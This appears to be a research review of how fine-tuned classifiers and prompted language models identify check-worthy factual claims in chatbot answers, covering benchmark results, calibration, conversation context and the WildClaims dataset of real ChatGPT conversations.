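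BERT beat the best prompted model on every dataset except the tweets. The margin was under 0.05 for the debates, environmental claims and speeches, and Majer and Šnajder doubt that such a small gain justifies the cost of labelling. The margin was larger for the news articles, where BERT scored 0.771 and the best prompted model 0.670 on the same test. Prompting still requires some labelled claims, because developers need them to compare prompts. With gpt-4-turbo, the prompt with the fullest guidelines was not the best one for four of the five datasets, which only a test against human labels could reveal.

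### Doubtful labels and leaked answers

Some of the models' errors look more like errors in the gold labels. The labellers of the governors' speeches counted "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as verifiable, although it is a promise with no date or place. In the news data, the gold label is negative for a statement that there is no strong evidence for vitamin C as a cure or preventive for Covid-19, but positive for "Vaccines, by their nature, are reactive." All three models chose the opposite label for both of these news statements, and most readers would probably agree with the models.

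Other errors came from missing knowledge. One company's report said that the "SBTi" had approved its revised "SBT" (a target for cutting emissions). Unlike the human labellers, the models could not look up unfamiliar abbreviations, and they rejected the sentence. In the tweets, sarcasm may have misled the models.

The high scores on the ClaimBuster debates may be inflated. The dataset has been public for years, so its sentences and labels may have been in the GPT models' training data, a problem known as data leakage. Majer and Šnajder suspect this because Llama scored about as well as the GPT models on the other datasets but lower on ClaimBuster, where it reached 0.637 with the fullest prompt. The choice of test sentences also helped every model. Majer and Šnajder used only the 1,032 sentences whose labels ClaimBuster's experts agreed on, which leaves out the cases that people find hard.

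### Ranking claims by probability

A prompted model can also rank claims. Before it writes an answer, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Majer and Šnajder sorted claims by the probability of the token for the positive label, such as "Yes". This gives a priority list like ClaimBuster's without training a classifier.

They measured the quality of the list partly by average precision. For each check-worthy claim, this takes the share of claims from the top of the list down to that one that are check-worthy, and then averages those shares. If the check-worthy claims in a list of five are in positions 1, 2 and 4, average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. The average precision of gpt-4-turbo was 0.951 for the debates, 0.767 for environmental claims and 0.552 for the Covid-19 tweets.

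They also measured calibration, meaning how well the probabilities match reality. If a model gives 80% to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by probability, ten in this case, and averages the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. With its best prompts, gpt-4-turbo had an error of 0.03 on the debates and 0.35 on the tweets.

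Majer and Šnajder conclude that models that label claims accurately can also rank them. In their tests, nine of the ten tweets that gpt-4-turbo ranked highest were check-worthy. This suggests that even poorly calibrated probabilities can be useful for ranking, which depends only on their order. A chatbot service limited to five searches per answer could therefore use those searches on the claims at the top of the list, but it could not rely on a rule such as "check everything above 50%".

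### A prompt in ten steps

Several later prompts break the judgement into smaller questions. In *MultiCW*, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) wrote six prompts for a new multilingual dataset, one of which turns their definition of check-worthiness into ten steps. A yes to any of steps 1 to 4 counts in favour of checking the claim, and a yes to any of steps 5 to 9 counts against it. The table applies the steps to two claims from the Ottawa reply. The answers are one reasonable reading and did not come from a model.

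| Step | Question, shortened | A yes counts | "Canada is a country" | July hotel price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it have significant implications for policy, safety, health or society? | For | No | No |
| 2 | Is it controversial or disputed? | For | No | No |
| 3 | Could it affect many people, sway opinion, shape decisions or drive behaviour? | For | No | Yes |
| 4 | Does it come from a public figure or influential institution? | For | No | No |
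| 5 | Is it purely subjective? | Against | No | No |
| 6 | Is it trivial, with no effect on many people's understanding or decisions? | Against | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Is it common knowledge? | Against | Yes | No |
| 8 | Is it about an insignificant named entity? | Against | No | No |
| 9 | Does it lack public significance, wide impact or potential harm to society? | Against | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Is it check-worthy? | – | No | No |

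The last step combines the others. With a₁ to a₉ for the answers:

check-worthy = (a₁ or a₂ or a₃ or a₄) and not (a₅ or a₆ or a₇ or a₈ or a₉)

One reason against checking a claim therefore outweighs any number of reasons for it. Step 9 is especially strict because of the word "or". If a model takes it literally, it will rule out any claim that does not have all three of public significance, wide impact and the potential to harm society.

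The prompt correctly excludes "Canada is a country", but it also excludes the hotel price. The price can shape a decision, so it gets a yes at step 3, but steps 6 and 9 exclude it because the decision affects only one traveller. Hyben and colleagues intended to exclude such claims. They give a shop's closing time as an example of a claim that is not check-worthy, because little would follow if it were false. This standard makes sense for a newsroom looking for public misinformation but, like ClaimBuster's test of public interest, it doesn't consider whether the claim matters to the person who asked.

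Other steps also work badly in a private chat:

- Step 4 can't separate the claims in a chatbot's answer from one another, because they all come from the same chatbot, unless the answer attributes some of them to somebody else.
- Step 8 would exclude a small clinic or a village guesthouse, even if the user's whole question was about it.
- Step 7 mentions "widely accepted facts" alongside common knowledge, so it could exclude a fact that mainly specialists know, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. The model must also decide whether the dose in the answer is the accepted one, which is close to deciding whether the claim is true.

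A developer could adapt the prompt by dropping steps 4 and 8, limiting step 7 to what the user probably knows, and replacing "many people" and "society" with "the person asking" in the other steps. The claim about the hotel price would then pass, and "Canada is a country" would still fail at step 7. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

The prompt also tells the model not to display any explanations. Step-by-step prompts usually help because the model writes down its intermediate answers and can build on them. A model that is allowed to write only "Yes" or "No", and has no hidden reasoning, might not work through the ten steps at all. Having the model output its nine answers and applying the formula in ordinary code would be safer, and would let a developer see which step had excluded a claim.

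### Prompted and fine-tuned models on MultiCW

Hyben and colleagues compared their five step-by-step prompts in a small pilot and used the best one in the main test. It is not the prompt above, but it also has ten steps and draws on the CheckThat! guidelines. They added the sixth prompt, a short one under which a sentence is check-worthy only if it contains a verifiable claim that could be harmful.

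The chosen ten-step prompt ends with a loose rule, unlike the strict rule in the other prompt. A text probably qualifies if it meets any of several conditions, such as containing a verifiable statement, concerning a public matter or citing no sources. Taken literally, this includes the hotel price, "Canada is a country" and even "What a great idea for a trip!", which cites no sources. The same team's other ten-step prompt gives the opposite result for the hotel price and for Canada.

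MultiCW contains 123,722 texts in 16 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. The texts cover health, politics, environment, science, sport, entertainment and history, though politics and health dominate and history is rare. Half the texts are "noisy", with the slang and spelling mistakes of social media, and the other half are "structured", with formal, grammatical sentences. About half are check-worthy, so flagging every text would be right about 50% of the time.

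The researchers fine-tuned three models on the dataset and prompted 15 others. The table shows the accuracy of all three fine-tuned models and some of the prompted ones.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Ten-step prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 92% | – | – |
| XLM-R | 92% | – | – |
| LESA | 79% | – | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B | – | 79% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 75% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 74% | 65% |
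| GPT-4o mini | – | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 65% | 73% |

The best prompted model scored 13 percentage points below the best fine-tuned ones. Nemotron scored well above 50% with the ten-step prompt, so it clearly did not apply the final rule literally. No prompt suited every model. The longer prompt raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score by 16 points but lowered GPT-4.1's by 8. All the prompted models were at least a generation old when the paper came out in February 2026.

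The fine-tuned models' lead partly reflects how Hyben and colleagues built the dataset. Their sources contained no structured texts labelled not check-worthy, so they took sentences from Wikipedia and gave them all that label because they considered Wikipedia common knowledge. The structured check-worthy texts came from fact-checking material. A fine-tuned model can therefore score well by learning to recognise encyclopedic style. mDeBERTa was right on 97% of structured texts but only 88% of noisy ones.

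Chatbots often write in the style of an encyclopedia, so a model trained on MultiCW would probably dismiss many of their claims as not worth checking. Wikipedia also contains many facts that few readers know, such as the populations of small towns.

The noisy texts have a similar problem. In 11 of the 16 languages, the sources had no noisy texts labelled not check-worthy, so Hyben and colleagues filled the gap mainly with machine translations from English. mDeBERTa's accuracy averages about 95% in those 11 languages and 87% in the other five, which include English. Nemotron, which was not trained on the dataset, shows the same pattern, averaging 84% and 70%. The translated texts were probably easier to recognise as not worth checking. Hyben and colleagues instead attribute differences between languages to how they express claims.

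The fine-tuned models held up fairly well in four languages they had not been trained on. mDeBERTa was right 87% of the time and XLM-R 81%.

### Results with newer models

Two 2026 papers with authors at the fact-checking company Factiverse reach nearly opposite results when they compare GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same classifier. The classifier is a fine-tuned large version of XLM-R that Factiverse uses in its product.

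Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, gave the models a prompt that places high-stakes claims about society and claims with statistics in the top tiers, isolated incidents and hearsay near the bottom, and personal stories and greetings lower still. The prompt includes six examples, and the model returns a score from 0 to 1. Amatya and Setty (2026), in *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, asked only whether a search engine could verify the text, and gave "Apple's CEO is Tim Cook" as an example of text that it could.

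| | Tiered prompt: 2016 debates | Tiered prompt: CheckThat! 2024 | Search-engine prompt: English | Search-engine prompt: 114 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | F1 (check-worthy) | F1 (check-worthy) | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.731 | 0.618 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.631 | 0.761 | 0.689 | 0.749 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R | 0.505 | 0.547 | 0.905 | 0.728 |
| Flagging everything | 0.418 | 0.505 | – | – |

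The classifier was the same in both papers, so the reversal must come from the prompts and the test data. The search-engine prompt puts the large models at a disadvantage because it has them judge verifiability, while the labels record check-worthiness. The test data also came from Factiverse's product, and XLM-R was trained on similar data. The English comparison is also doubtful because the paper's error analysis gives GPT-5.2 a score of 0.85 in English, not 0.618.

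The tiered prompt is a fairer test of what current models can do with written criteria. With it, both models beat the fine-tuned XLM-R classifier, even though XLM-R had been trained on sentences from ClaimBuster and CheckThat!. However, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.685 on the 2016 debates, far below the 0.927 that the much weaker gpt-4-turbo reached in Majer and Šnajder's test. The two tests used different prompts, but the difference in sentences probably matters more, because the 2016 set isn't limited to sentences on which experts agreed.

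Fine-tuned classifiers are still much cheaper and faster than prompted language models. Amatya and Setty estimate that classifying 1,000 claims costs $0.002 with a fine-tuned XLM-R, $0.25 with GPT-5.2 and $4.35 with Claude Opus 4.6. A typical claim took about 1 millisecond with XLM-R, 0.4 seconds with GPT-5.2 and 1.7 seconds with Claude. The large models' replies also didn't always follow the required format, and the researchers had to convert about 7% of GPT-5.2's replies and 11% of Claude's into a yes or no.

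Larger models are not always better at this task. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, label 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum using ClaimBuster's three labels. OLMo2-32B, a medium-sized model, did best. Its kappa with a human expert was 0.365 on the three labels and 0.483 when the researchers merged the two labels for claims not worth checking. Kappa between pairs of human experts ranged from 0.485 to 0.627 on the three labels.

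The models had the most trouble with unimportant factual claims, such as "Canada is a country". OLMo2-32B agreed with the expert on only about a quarter of the claims that the expert had labelled unimportant. ClaimBuster's human labellers had also found this category the hardest. Including an example of each label in the prompt didn't reliably help. For Command-R-104B, the largest model, agreement with the expert on claims from hateful messages fell from 55% to 32% when the prompt included examples.

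None of these datasets consists of chatbot answers. Joko and colleagues have, however, applied check-worthiness methods to such answers, and they describe the results as "fairly correlated" with human labels.

### Correcting a model with labelled examples

A developer can combine a prompt with a set of labelled claims without training the model. In the method that Amatya and colleagues propose, a program finds the k labelled claims closest in meaning to the new one and looks at how far the model's scores for them were from the human labels. It then adds the average error to the new score:

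corrected score = c + (1/k) × Σ (Yⱼ − cⱼ)

Here c is the model's score for the new claim, cⱼ is its score for a similar claim j, and Yⱼ is 1 if people labelled claim j check-worthy and 0 if they did not.

Suppose a model suited to political debates gives the Ottawa hotel price a score of 0.3. Suppose it also scores the three closest labelled claims, giving 0.2 to a rail fare, 0.4 to a museum's opening hours and 0.3 to the location of Paris. People labelled the first two check-worthy and the third not. If check-worthy counts as 1 and not check-worthy as 0, the errors (label minus score) are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3. Adding their average, about 0.37, to the hotel price's score raises it to 0.67, above the usual threshold of 0.5.

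The method helped small models most. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had labelled 66% of the debate sentences check-worthy when 26% were. With ten neighbours per claim, its F1, averaged over the two labels and weighted by their frequency, rose from 0.568 to 0.760. GPT-5.2's results barely changed on the debates.

The correction can also make a score worse, because claims with similar wording are not always similarly important. People labelled "I have no loans from Russia" check-worthy, but Gemma gave it 0.3 and the correction lowered this to −0.33. The method also needs a suitable set of labelled claims. Amatya and colleagues used over 1,300 from debates and 2,400 from CheckThat!, and a chatbot service would need claims labelled with private users in mind.

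### Can a model judge its own claims?

A chatbot company might use the same model to write an answer and to decide which claims in that answer need checking. Research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, gives some reason for concern about this, although it deals with the quality of answers, not check-worthiness.

This bias is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for confusing bias with this justified preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgements of the same answers. The bias also varies between models. In one comparison in *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers relative to other judges by up to 90%, while others underrated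 theirs by up to 38%.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would not have solved the problem. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken the bias.

This bias might not carry over to check-worthiness. A model could overrate its answer about Ottawa and still identify a hotel price as needing a source. The risk is greatest when the prompt has the model judge whether a claim is likely to be false, as the prompts based on CheckThat! do, or whether it matches accepted facts. A model that has just written a wrong price has little reason to rate it as likely to be false. A different model might catch the error, though two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

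To test directly whether models are biased when judging their own claims, researchers could take claims from two chatbots, have people label which are check-worthy, and ask each model to select the check-worthy ones from both sets. If each model missed more of its own check-worthy claims than the other model missed in the same set, that would be evidence of bias. Until then, it seems sensible to use a separate model for the selection and to ask it about the reader's needs rather than whether the claim sounds true.

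## How conversation history changes the judgement

Conversation history is every turn of a chat before the message being judged. It can show what a claim refers to, whether the chatbot is asserting it as fact or writing it as part of a story or persona, and what the user will do with it.

Joko and colleagues give the example "It was released in 2010", which nobody can look up without knowing from the conversation that "it" refers to the first iPad. Sometimes most of the claim is in an earlier turn. If a user asks "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", a program that reads only the answer finds nothing to check. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on fact-checking audio, warns that classifiers that read one sentence at a time miss claims spread over a question and its answer.

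### One sentence in three conversations

Suppose a chatbot writes "It opens at ten on Mondays." On its own, the sentence is too vague to verify. The table shows it in three invented conversations.

| Earlier in the chat | What "it" is | Fact or fiction? | What the user will do with it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor whose only free day in Ottawa is a Monday asks about a small museum | The museum | Fact | Plan the day | Check-worthy |
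| A user asks for a ghost story set in a made-up museum | The made-up museum | Fiction | Read the story | Not a factual claim |
| Someone abroad with no plans to visit asks what the small museum is like | The museum | Fact | Nothing in particular | Probably not worth a check |

The third judgement is the least certain, because the person may book a flight next week, and a rule that every factual claim needs a source would apply even if they were only curious.

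The conversation history can also make an outside source unnecessary. If the visitor had pasted the museum's current opening hours into the chat, the program could check the sentence against them without searching.

Decontextualisation, the rewriting step in claim extraction, only clarifies what a sentence refers to. Here it would name the museum, so that someone could look up the claim. In the ghost story it might produce "The Museum of Lost Hours opens at ten on Mondays", which looks like an ordinary factual claim. A classifier that receives only the rewritten claim cannot tell whether it comes from a story or whether anyone plans to act on it.

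### Personas and stories

Google's LaMDA could improvise a persona and make claims as that persona, so Thoppilan and colleagues did not require an outside source for claims about people the public would not recognise. "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source under this rule, but a claim about when Julius Caesar was born does.

The exemption makes sense if the user knows that the baker is invented, since no source could confirm the cakes and nobody is relying on them. It is riskier when the user has not asked for a persona. In the Ottawa reply, the chatbot says "I compared several booking sites before answering". A labeller might exempt this too, because it is a claim the chatbot makes about itself, but a traveller could take it as a reason to trust the hotel price. The conversation history shows that the user asked for travel advice, not a role-play, so the sentence still needs a check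 against the program's log.

A persona can also make claims about the real world. If the invented baker adds that raw flour is safe to eat, the user might believe it and act on it. LaMDA's exemption does not cover this, because the claim is about flour, not the baker.

Fiction raises the same problem. Joko and colleagues describe a real conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for a fake lawsuit about being punched in an Ontario park, and the reply cited a "Torture Act" that does not exist. Another user asked how English knights and samurai would have reacted to each other in the 14th century. The reply described Bushido as an unwritten samurai code of the time, a claim that Joko and colleagues say needs verification. A reader could easily take this background as history, even though the meeting is imaginary.

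Labelling a whole conversation as fiction is therefore too crude. It would be better to ask whether a reader could reasonably take each sentence as true of the real world. The remark about Bushido passes this test, but the ghost story's opening hours do not. For the Torture Act, the answer depends on the user's purpose, because a made-up law is harmless in a joke but could embarrass someone who uses the document as a template for a real claim.

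### What surrounding text did to political claims

The most direct experiment on context and check-worthiness used political claims. Majer and Šnajder gave prompted models the claim alone, the claim with surrounding text, the claim with metadata, or the claim with both.

For US presidential debates, the surrounding text was the four preceding statements, and the metadata was the speaker's identity, party and title, plus the statement's sentiment. For governors' speeches, the surrounding text was one sentence before and one after, and the metadata was the speaker's identity and party. The models judged check-worthiness in the debates but only factuality in the speeches. The table shows F1 with the fullest prompt.

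| Model | Material | Claim alone | With surrounding text | With metadata | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-turbo | Debates | 0.927 | 0.872 | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Debates | 0.862 | 0.528 | 0.832 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3 8B | Debates | 0.637 | 0.552 | 0.736 | 0.556 |
| gpt-4-turbo | Speeches | 0.563 | 0.727 | 0.592 | 0.732 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Speeches | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
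| Llama 3 8B | Speeches | 0.651 | 0.803 | 0.628 | 0.805 |

Including the surrounding text lowered every model's score on the debates, and gpt-3.5-turbo's fell by a third of a point. On the speeches, it raised the scores of gpt-4-turbo and Llama considerably and made little difference to gpt-3.5-turbo's.

The speeches are full of pronouns such as "I" and "we", and a sentence like "We cut it by half" means little without the one before it. The people who labelled the speeches saw the neighbouring sentences, and their guidelines explained how to use them. The debate labellers had to press a button to see the preceding statements, and did so in only 14% of cases. Most of the debate labels were therefore based on the sentence alone, so the models were given extra text that the labellers had mostly not used and that could easily distract the models.

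Majer and Šnajder attribute the drop to missing information about who was speaking. Debates include moderators and audience members as well as candidates, but the prompts identified speakers only as "A" and "B". The results for gpt-3.5-turbo partly support this explanation, because adding metadata to the surrounding text raised its score from 0.528 to 0.749, though this was still well below the 0.862 it reached with no context. For the other two models, adding metadata recovered almost none of the loss.

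The gains on the speeches are also hard to interpret. When Majer and Šnajder added surrounding text, they also added instructions on how to use it, so the text may not account for all of the improvement. Moreover, gpt-4-turbo had been rejecting too many sentences, and anything that made it flag more could have raised its F1. Even its best score with context, 0.732, is below the 0.779 it would get by flagging every sentence.

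Metadata alone was less disruptive on the debates. With a shorter prompt that explained the labels but gave no examples, adding metadata raised all three models' scores by between 0.01 and 0.07. A chatbot's answer has no candidate or party attached, so the closest equivalent might be what the user has mentioned about their job or plans. This experiment can't show whether that would help, because neither set of labels depends on what a particular reader needs.

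Long histories can distract models on other tasks too. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 90% of 48 tasks when the prompt left out its earlier replies, but on only 69% when the prompt included them. A claim-checking program could also leave out the chatbot's earlier replies and keep the user's messages, which are the best evidence of what the user wants. But the program would then fail whenever "it" referred to something only the chatbot had mentioned.

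### Factual and personal replies in dialogue

Research on fact-checking dialogue has had to separate claims from small talk. In *DialFact*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected 22,245 replies to conversations about Wikipedia topics, some written by people and others generated by software. A reply counts as verifiable if it contains at least one piece of information that Wikipedia could confirm or contradict, and as non-verifiable if it contains only personal opinions or personal information.

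In one example, a speaker mentions having family in Ireland and asks whether the other person has been there. The reply "I haven't been but want to!" is non-verifiable, while "I haven't been. Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?" is verifiable and wrong. A program without the conversation history would probably miss the second reply, because it doesn't mention Ireland and its only claim about the world is phrased as a question.

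Labellers often disagreed about whether a reply was verifiable, even though they could read the conversation (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49). Gupta and colleagues attribute this to replies that could be either a personal opinion or an attempt to state a fact, such as "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time". Reading the earlier conversation doesn't show which was meant.

Like other verifiability filters, the split removes small talk but keeps obvious facts, such as Ireland being an island in the North Atlantic.

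### Rewriting a claim with help from the dialogue

About 42% of the claims in DialFact contain a pronoun. In *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023) found that replacing each pronoun with the name it stands for had mixed results. The share of relevant documents that their system retrieved rose from 57% to 67%, because the search now included the right names. But the accuracy of the verdicts fell slightly, from 44.1% to 42.7%. Some pronouns had been replaced with the wrong name, so the system looked for evidence about the wrong thing.

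Chamoun and colleagues got better results by leaving the claim unchanged and using the conversation history to search. Their system retrieves the ten documents closest to the claim, plus the closest document to each earlier turn. If the claim mentions only "Paul" but the conversation has been about Paul McCartney, the earlier turns lead to the right article, and the system is less likely to pick Pope Paul I by mistake. This method found 82% of the relevant documents.

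The system also removes chatter, such as "Yes. I really like this band so I know," by splitting a reply into parts and keeping the part most similar to the evidence it has found. This improved the verdicts, but it would be a poor way to select claims from a chatbot's answer. The system has to search for evidence first, and it keeps only one part of the reply, even if the other parts also contain claims.

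Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, rewrite a claim only when the dialogue supports the rewrite. Their program replaces the pronoun and then gives the new version a score:

score = 0.4 × e + 0.2 × s + 0.4 × (1 − c)

A language model estimates the probability that the original claim, read with the dialogue, implies the rewrite, and the probability that the rewrite implies the original, read with the dialogue. The lower of the two is e. The model also estimates the probability of a contradiction in each direction, and c is the higher of the two. The last quantity, s, measures how similar the two versions are. For verification, the program uses the rewrite if the score is at least 0.70 and otherwise keeps the original.

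Suppose the visitor to Ottawa has asked about a museum and a cathedral, and the chatbot's last few messages were about the museum. With invented values, two rewrites of "It opens at ten on Mondays" might score as follows:

| Rewrite | e | s | c | Score | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at ten on Mondays | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| The cathedral opens at ten on Mondays | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.46 | No |

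Both rewrites are equally similar to the original, so similarity alone would not have caught the mistake.

Park and Zubiaga tested the method on DialFact, first giving the system the correct evidence and then only the top passage from its own search. The table shows macro-F1 for the verdicts, out of 100.

| Version of the claim | Correct evidence supplied | Evidence from the system's own search |
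|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| Always rewritten | 61.9 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten only if the score is high enough | 62.9 | 23.2 |

Rewriting claims selectively improved the complete system by only 0.6 points over using the original claims, and rewriting every claim made it worse. The system as a whole is weak, partly because it reads only one passage for each claim. Asking a language model to clean up the whole claim in one step did more damage. With correct evidence supplied, those rewrites scored 56.9, and fewer than 1% of them passed the test above.

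Showing earlier turns to the model that gave the verdicts did not in itself improve them. An appendix to *BiCon-Gate* reports that, with correct evidence supplied, the original claims scored 63.6 when the model saw no earlier turns and 61.1 when it saw two.

These results concern verification, but a wrong rewrite is just as bad for selecting claims. If the rewrite wrongly replaces "it" with "the cathedral", the program may skip the claim as one the visitor doesn't need, or check the wrong building's hours and report no error. Keeping the original wording avoids this mistake, but the selection step then needs the history to judge "It opens at ten on Mondays".

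### Background from Wikipedia instead of history

A program can also look outside the conversation for context. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) searches Wikipedia for the names in a claim and uses a language model to summarise the results in about 150 words. A classifier then uses the claim and the summary to determine whether the claim is verifiable. The paper does not test check-worthiness.

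One example is the tweet "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now". The tweet doesn't show that Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters, but Wikipedia does, so the classifier can reject the claim.

Li and colleagues tried this on Covid-19 tweets and governors' speeches with several models, some fine-tuned and some only prompted. With summaries by GPT-4o, accuracy improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and F1 in 14. The effect varied widely. A fine-tuned Mistral model's accuracy on the tweets rose from 61% to 73%, but its F1 on the speeches fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The method found names to look up in 92% of the tweets but only 38% of the sentences from speeches, which often depend on the text around them.

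Background can also make a vague claim look checkable. For "Alaska made history this year", the background included facts about Alaska's geography, and the classifier wrongly accepted the claim. In a test on 251 tweets, adding background summaries reduced the number of verifiable claims that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model missed from 23 to 7, but increased the number of tweets it wrongly accepted from 71 to 86. Its total errors only fell from 94 to 93. Human raters gave the summaries 2.93 out of 3 for relevance, but only 1.62 for helping to decide whether a claim was verifiable.

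Wikipedia can identify a fictional character, but it doesn't record whether a user asked for a story about a real place. If the ghost story were set in a real museum in Ottawa, background from Wikipedia would confirm that the museum exists, and might make the invented opening hours look more like a factual claim.

The method is also slow for a step that is supposed to save work. It processes about three claims a minute, so an answer with 23 claims would take nearly eight minutes, several times as long as VeriScore needs to extract and check them all. Running the lookups in parallel would help, but a service would still search for background on claims it might end up not checking.

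### A missing comparison

No study appears to have measured how much conversation history improves judgements of check-worthiness for chatbot answers. Joko and colleagues come closest with WildClaims, a dataset of claims from real ChatGPT conversations. They gave GPT-4.1 the full history both when it extracted the claims and when it judged them, but they report no run without it, so their results don't show whether the history helped or hurt.

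Other studies vary the context but test verification or contradiction detection rather than check-worthiness. *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (2026) compares verification of claims alone, with a few neighbouring sentences, and with the whole dialogue. Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues (2026), in *TRILOGUE*, label 187,544 turns of artificial podcast conversations as check-worthy or not, but test the effect of context only on verification. In *VISTA* (2025), access to the dialogue greatly improved the detection of contradictions between turns, which a program can't detect if it sees only the latest turn.

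Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by giving a classifier the same claims with no history, with only the user's latest message, and with the whole conversation. The latest message might be enough in many cases, because it often shows the subject and the purpose, and it would add less distracting text than a long chat.

The gold labels would have to come from people who had read the conversations. Someone who saw only "The Museum of Lost Hours opens at ten on Mondays" might reasonably label it check-worthy. A classifier that was also given the user's request for a ghost story would correctly label it not check-worthy, but would be marked wrong against that person's label.

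## How often real chatbot conversations contain check-worthy claims

Joko and colleagues created WildClaims to find out what share of real ChatGPT conversations contain at least one check-worthy claim. Their estimates range from 18% to 76%. All the estimates are based on the same 3,000 conversations, so they differ only because the researchers extracted, judged and counted claims in different ways.

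Earlier research on conversational search mostly studied people who ask for facts outright. In one test conversation from 2019, a user makes eleven requests about Uranus and Neptune, such as "Describe Uranus" and "Why is it tilted?" The user asks for information in every turn, so the system clearly has to look something up. ChatGPT users often want a document or a story instead, and the text they get also contains factual claims.

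In the fake lawsuit about a punch in an Ontario park, for example, the user wanted to sue for two dollars, and ChatGPT brought the case under the "Torture Act, RSO 1990, c T.21". No such law exists, but the reference follows the format of Ontario's statutes, so most readers couldn't tell that ChatGPT had made it up. In the conversation about English knights in 14th-century Japan, ChatGPT made the claim about Bushido, the samurai code, in a reply about what each side would think of the other's customs. When the user then asked what would happen if a knight fell for a Japanese lady, ChatGPT made another claim about the period, that he might need to learn Japanese bowing etiquette.

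A third user posted a link to their profile on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and asked how to improve it. ChatGPT wrote a new version in the freelancer's voice that listed experience with LinkedIn Sales Navigator and Hunter.io for market research, and with Salesforce, HubSpot and Zoho for customer data. Joko and colleagues point out that this implies claims about what the software can do, which someone should verify. The new profile also claims that the freelancer has used all five products. A client might hire someone because of that, but only the freelancer knows whether it is true, so looking it up would not help.

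### Three thousand conversations, two lists of claims

The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of about a million chats. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record what they wrote (*WildChat*, 2024). Joko and colleagues kept the 478,498 conversations in English and removed those about maths or coding, because checking them requires other tools. They then randomly sampled 3,000 of the roughly 80% that remained. In 57% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message. ChatGPT's 7,587 messages averaged 219 words.

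Two extractors, VeriScore and the short prompt by Huo and colleagues, then listed the claims in each message. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the conversation history.

| | Short prompt | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Claims per chatbot message | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Claims per conversation | 10.4 | 30.3 |
| Messages with at least one claim | 45.6% | 72.1% |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |

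Together the lists contain 121,905 claims, but many statements must appear in both, since the extractors read the same messages.

The short prompt extracted no claims from 55% of the conversations, compared with 21% for VeriScore. Joko and colleagues conclude that the prompt misses many claims. This may be partly because Huo and colleagues wrote it for answers to questions, and only a third of the user messages in WildClaims explicitly seek information. OpenAI's figures for everyday use, six to eight correct claims per answer, fall between the two extractors' averages.

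### What the human labellers accepted

Some of the extracted claims are as trivial as "Cows drink water", which Joko and colleagues give as an example of a claim nobody needs to verify. They define a check-worthy claim as one "worth checking and deemed necessary to be verified through external sources". This definition is partly circular, and it leaves the labeller to decide what makes a check necessary.

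Two of the researchers independently labelled 200 claims, 100 from each extractor, and a third decided where they disagreed. Each extractor's claims came from 100 different conversations. In the final labels, 40% of the short prompt's claims and 64% of VeriScore's were check-worthy. Cohen's kappa between the first two labellers was 0.672 for the short prompt's claims and 0.580 for VeriScore's.

The published figures imply that the two labellers agreed on 84 of the short prompt's 100 claims and 80 of VeriScore's. On the short prompt's claims, one labeller accepted 43 and the other 41, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.43 × 0.41 + 0.57 × 0.59, or about 0.51. A kappa of 0.672 then gives an agreement rate of 0.84.

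| Number of claims | Short prompt | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers said check-worthy | 34 | 51 |
| The labellers disagreed | 16 | 20 |
| Both said not check-worthy | 50 | 29 |
| Final label: check-worthy | 40 | 64 |

The third researcher accepted 6 of the 16 disputed claims from the short prompt and 13 of the 20 from VeriScore. About a fifth of the check-worthy labels on VeriScore's list therefore depend on the third researcher's tie-breaking vote.

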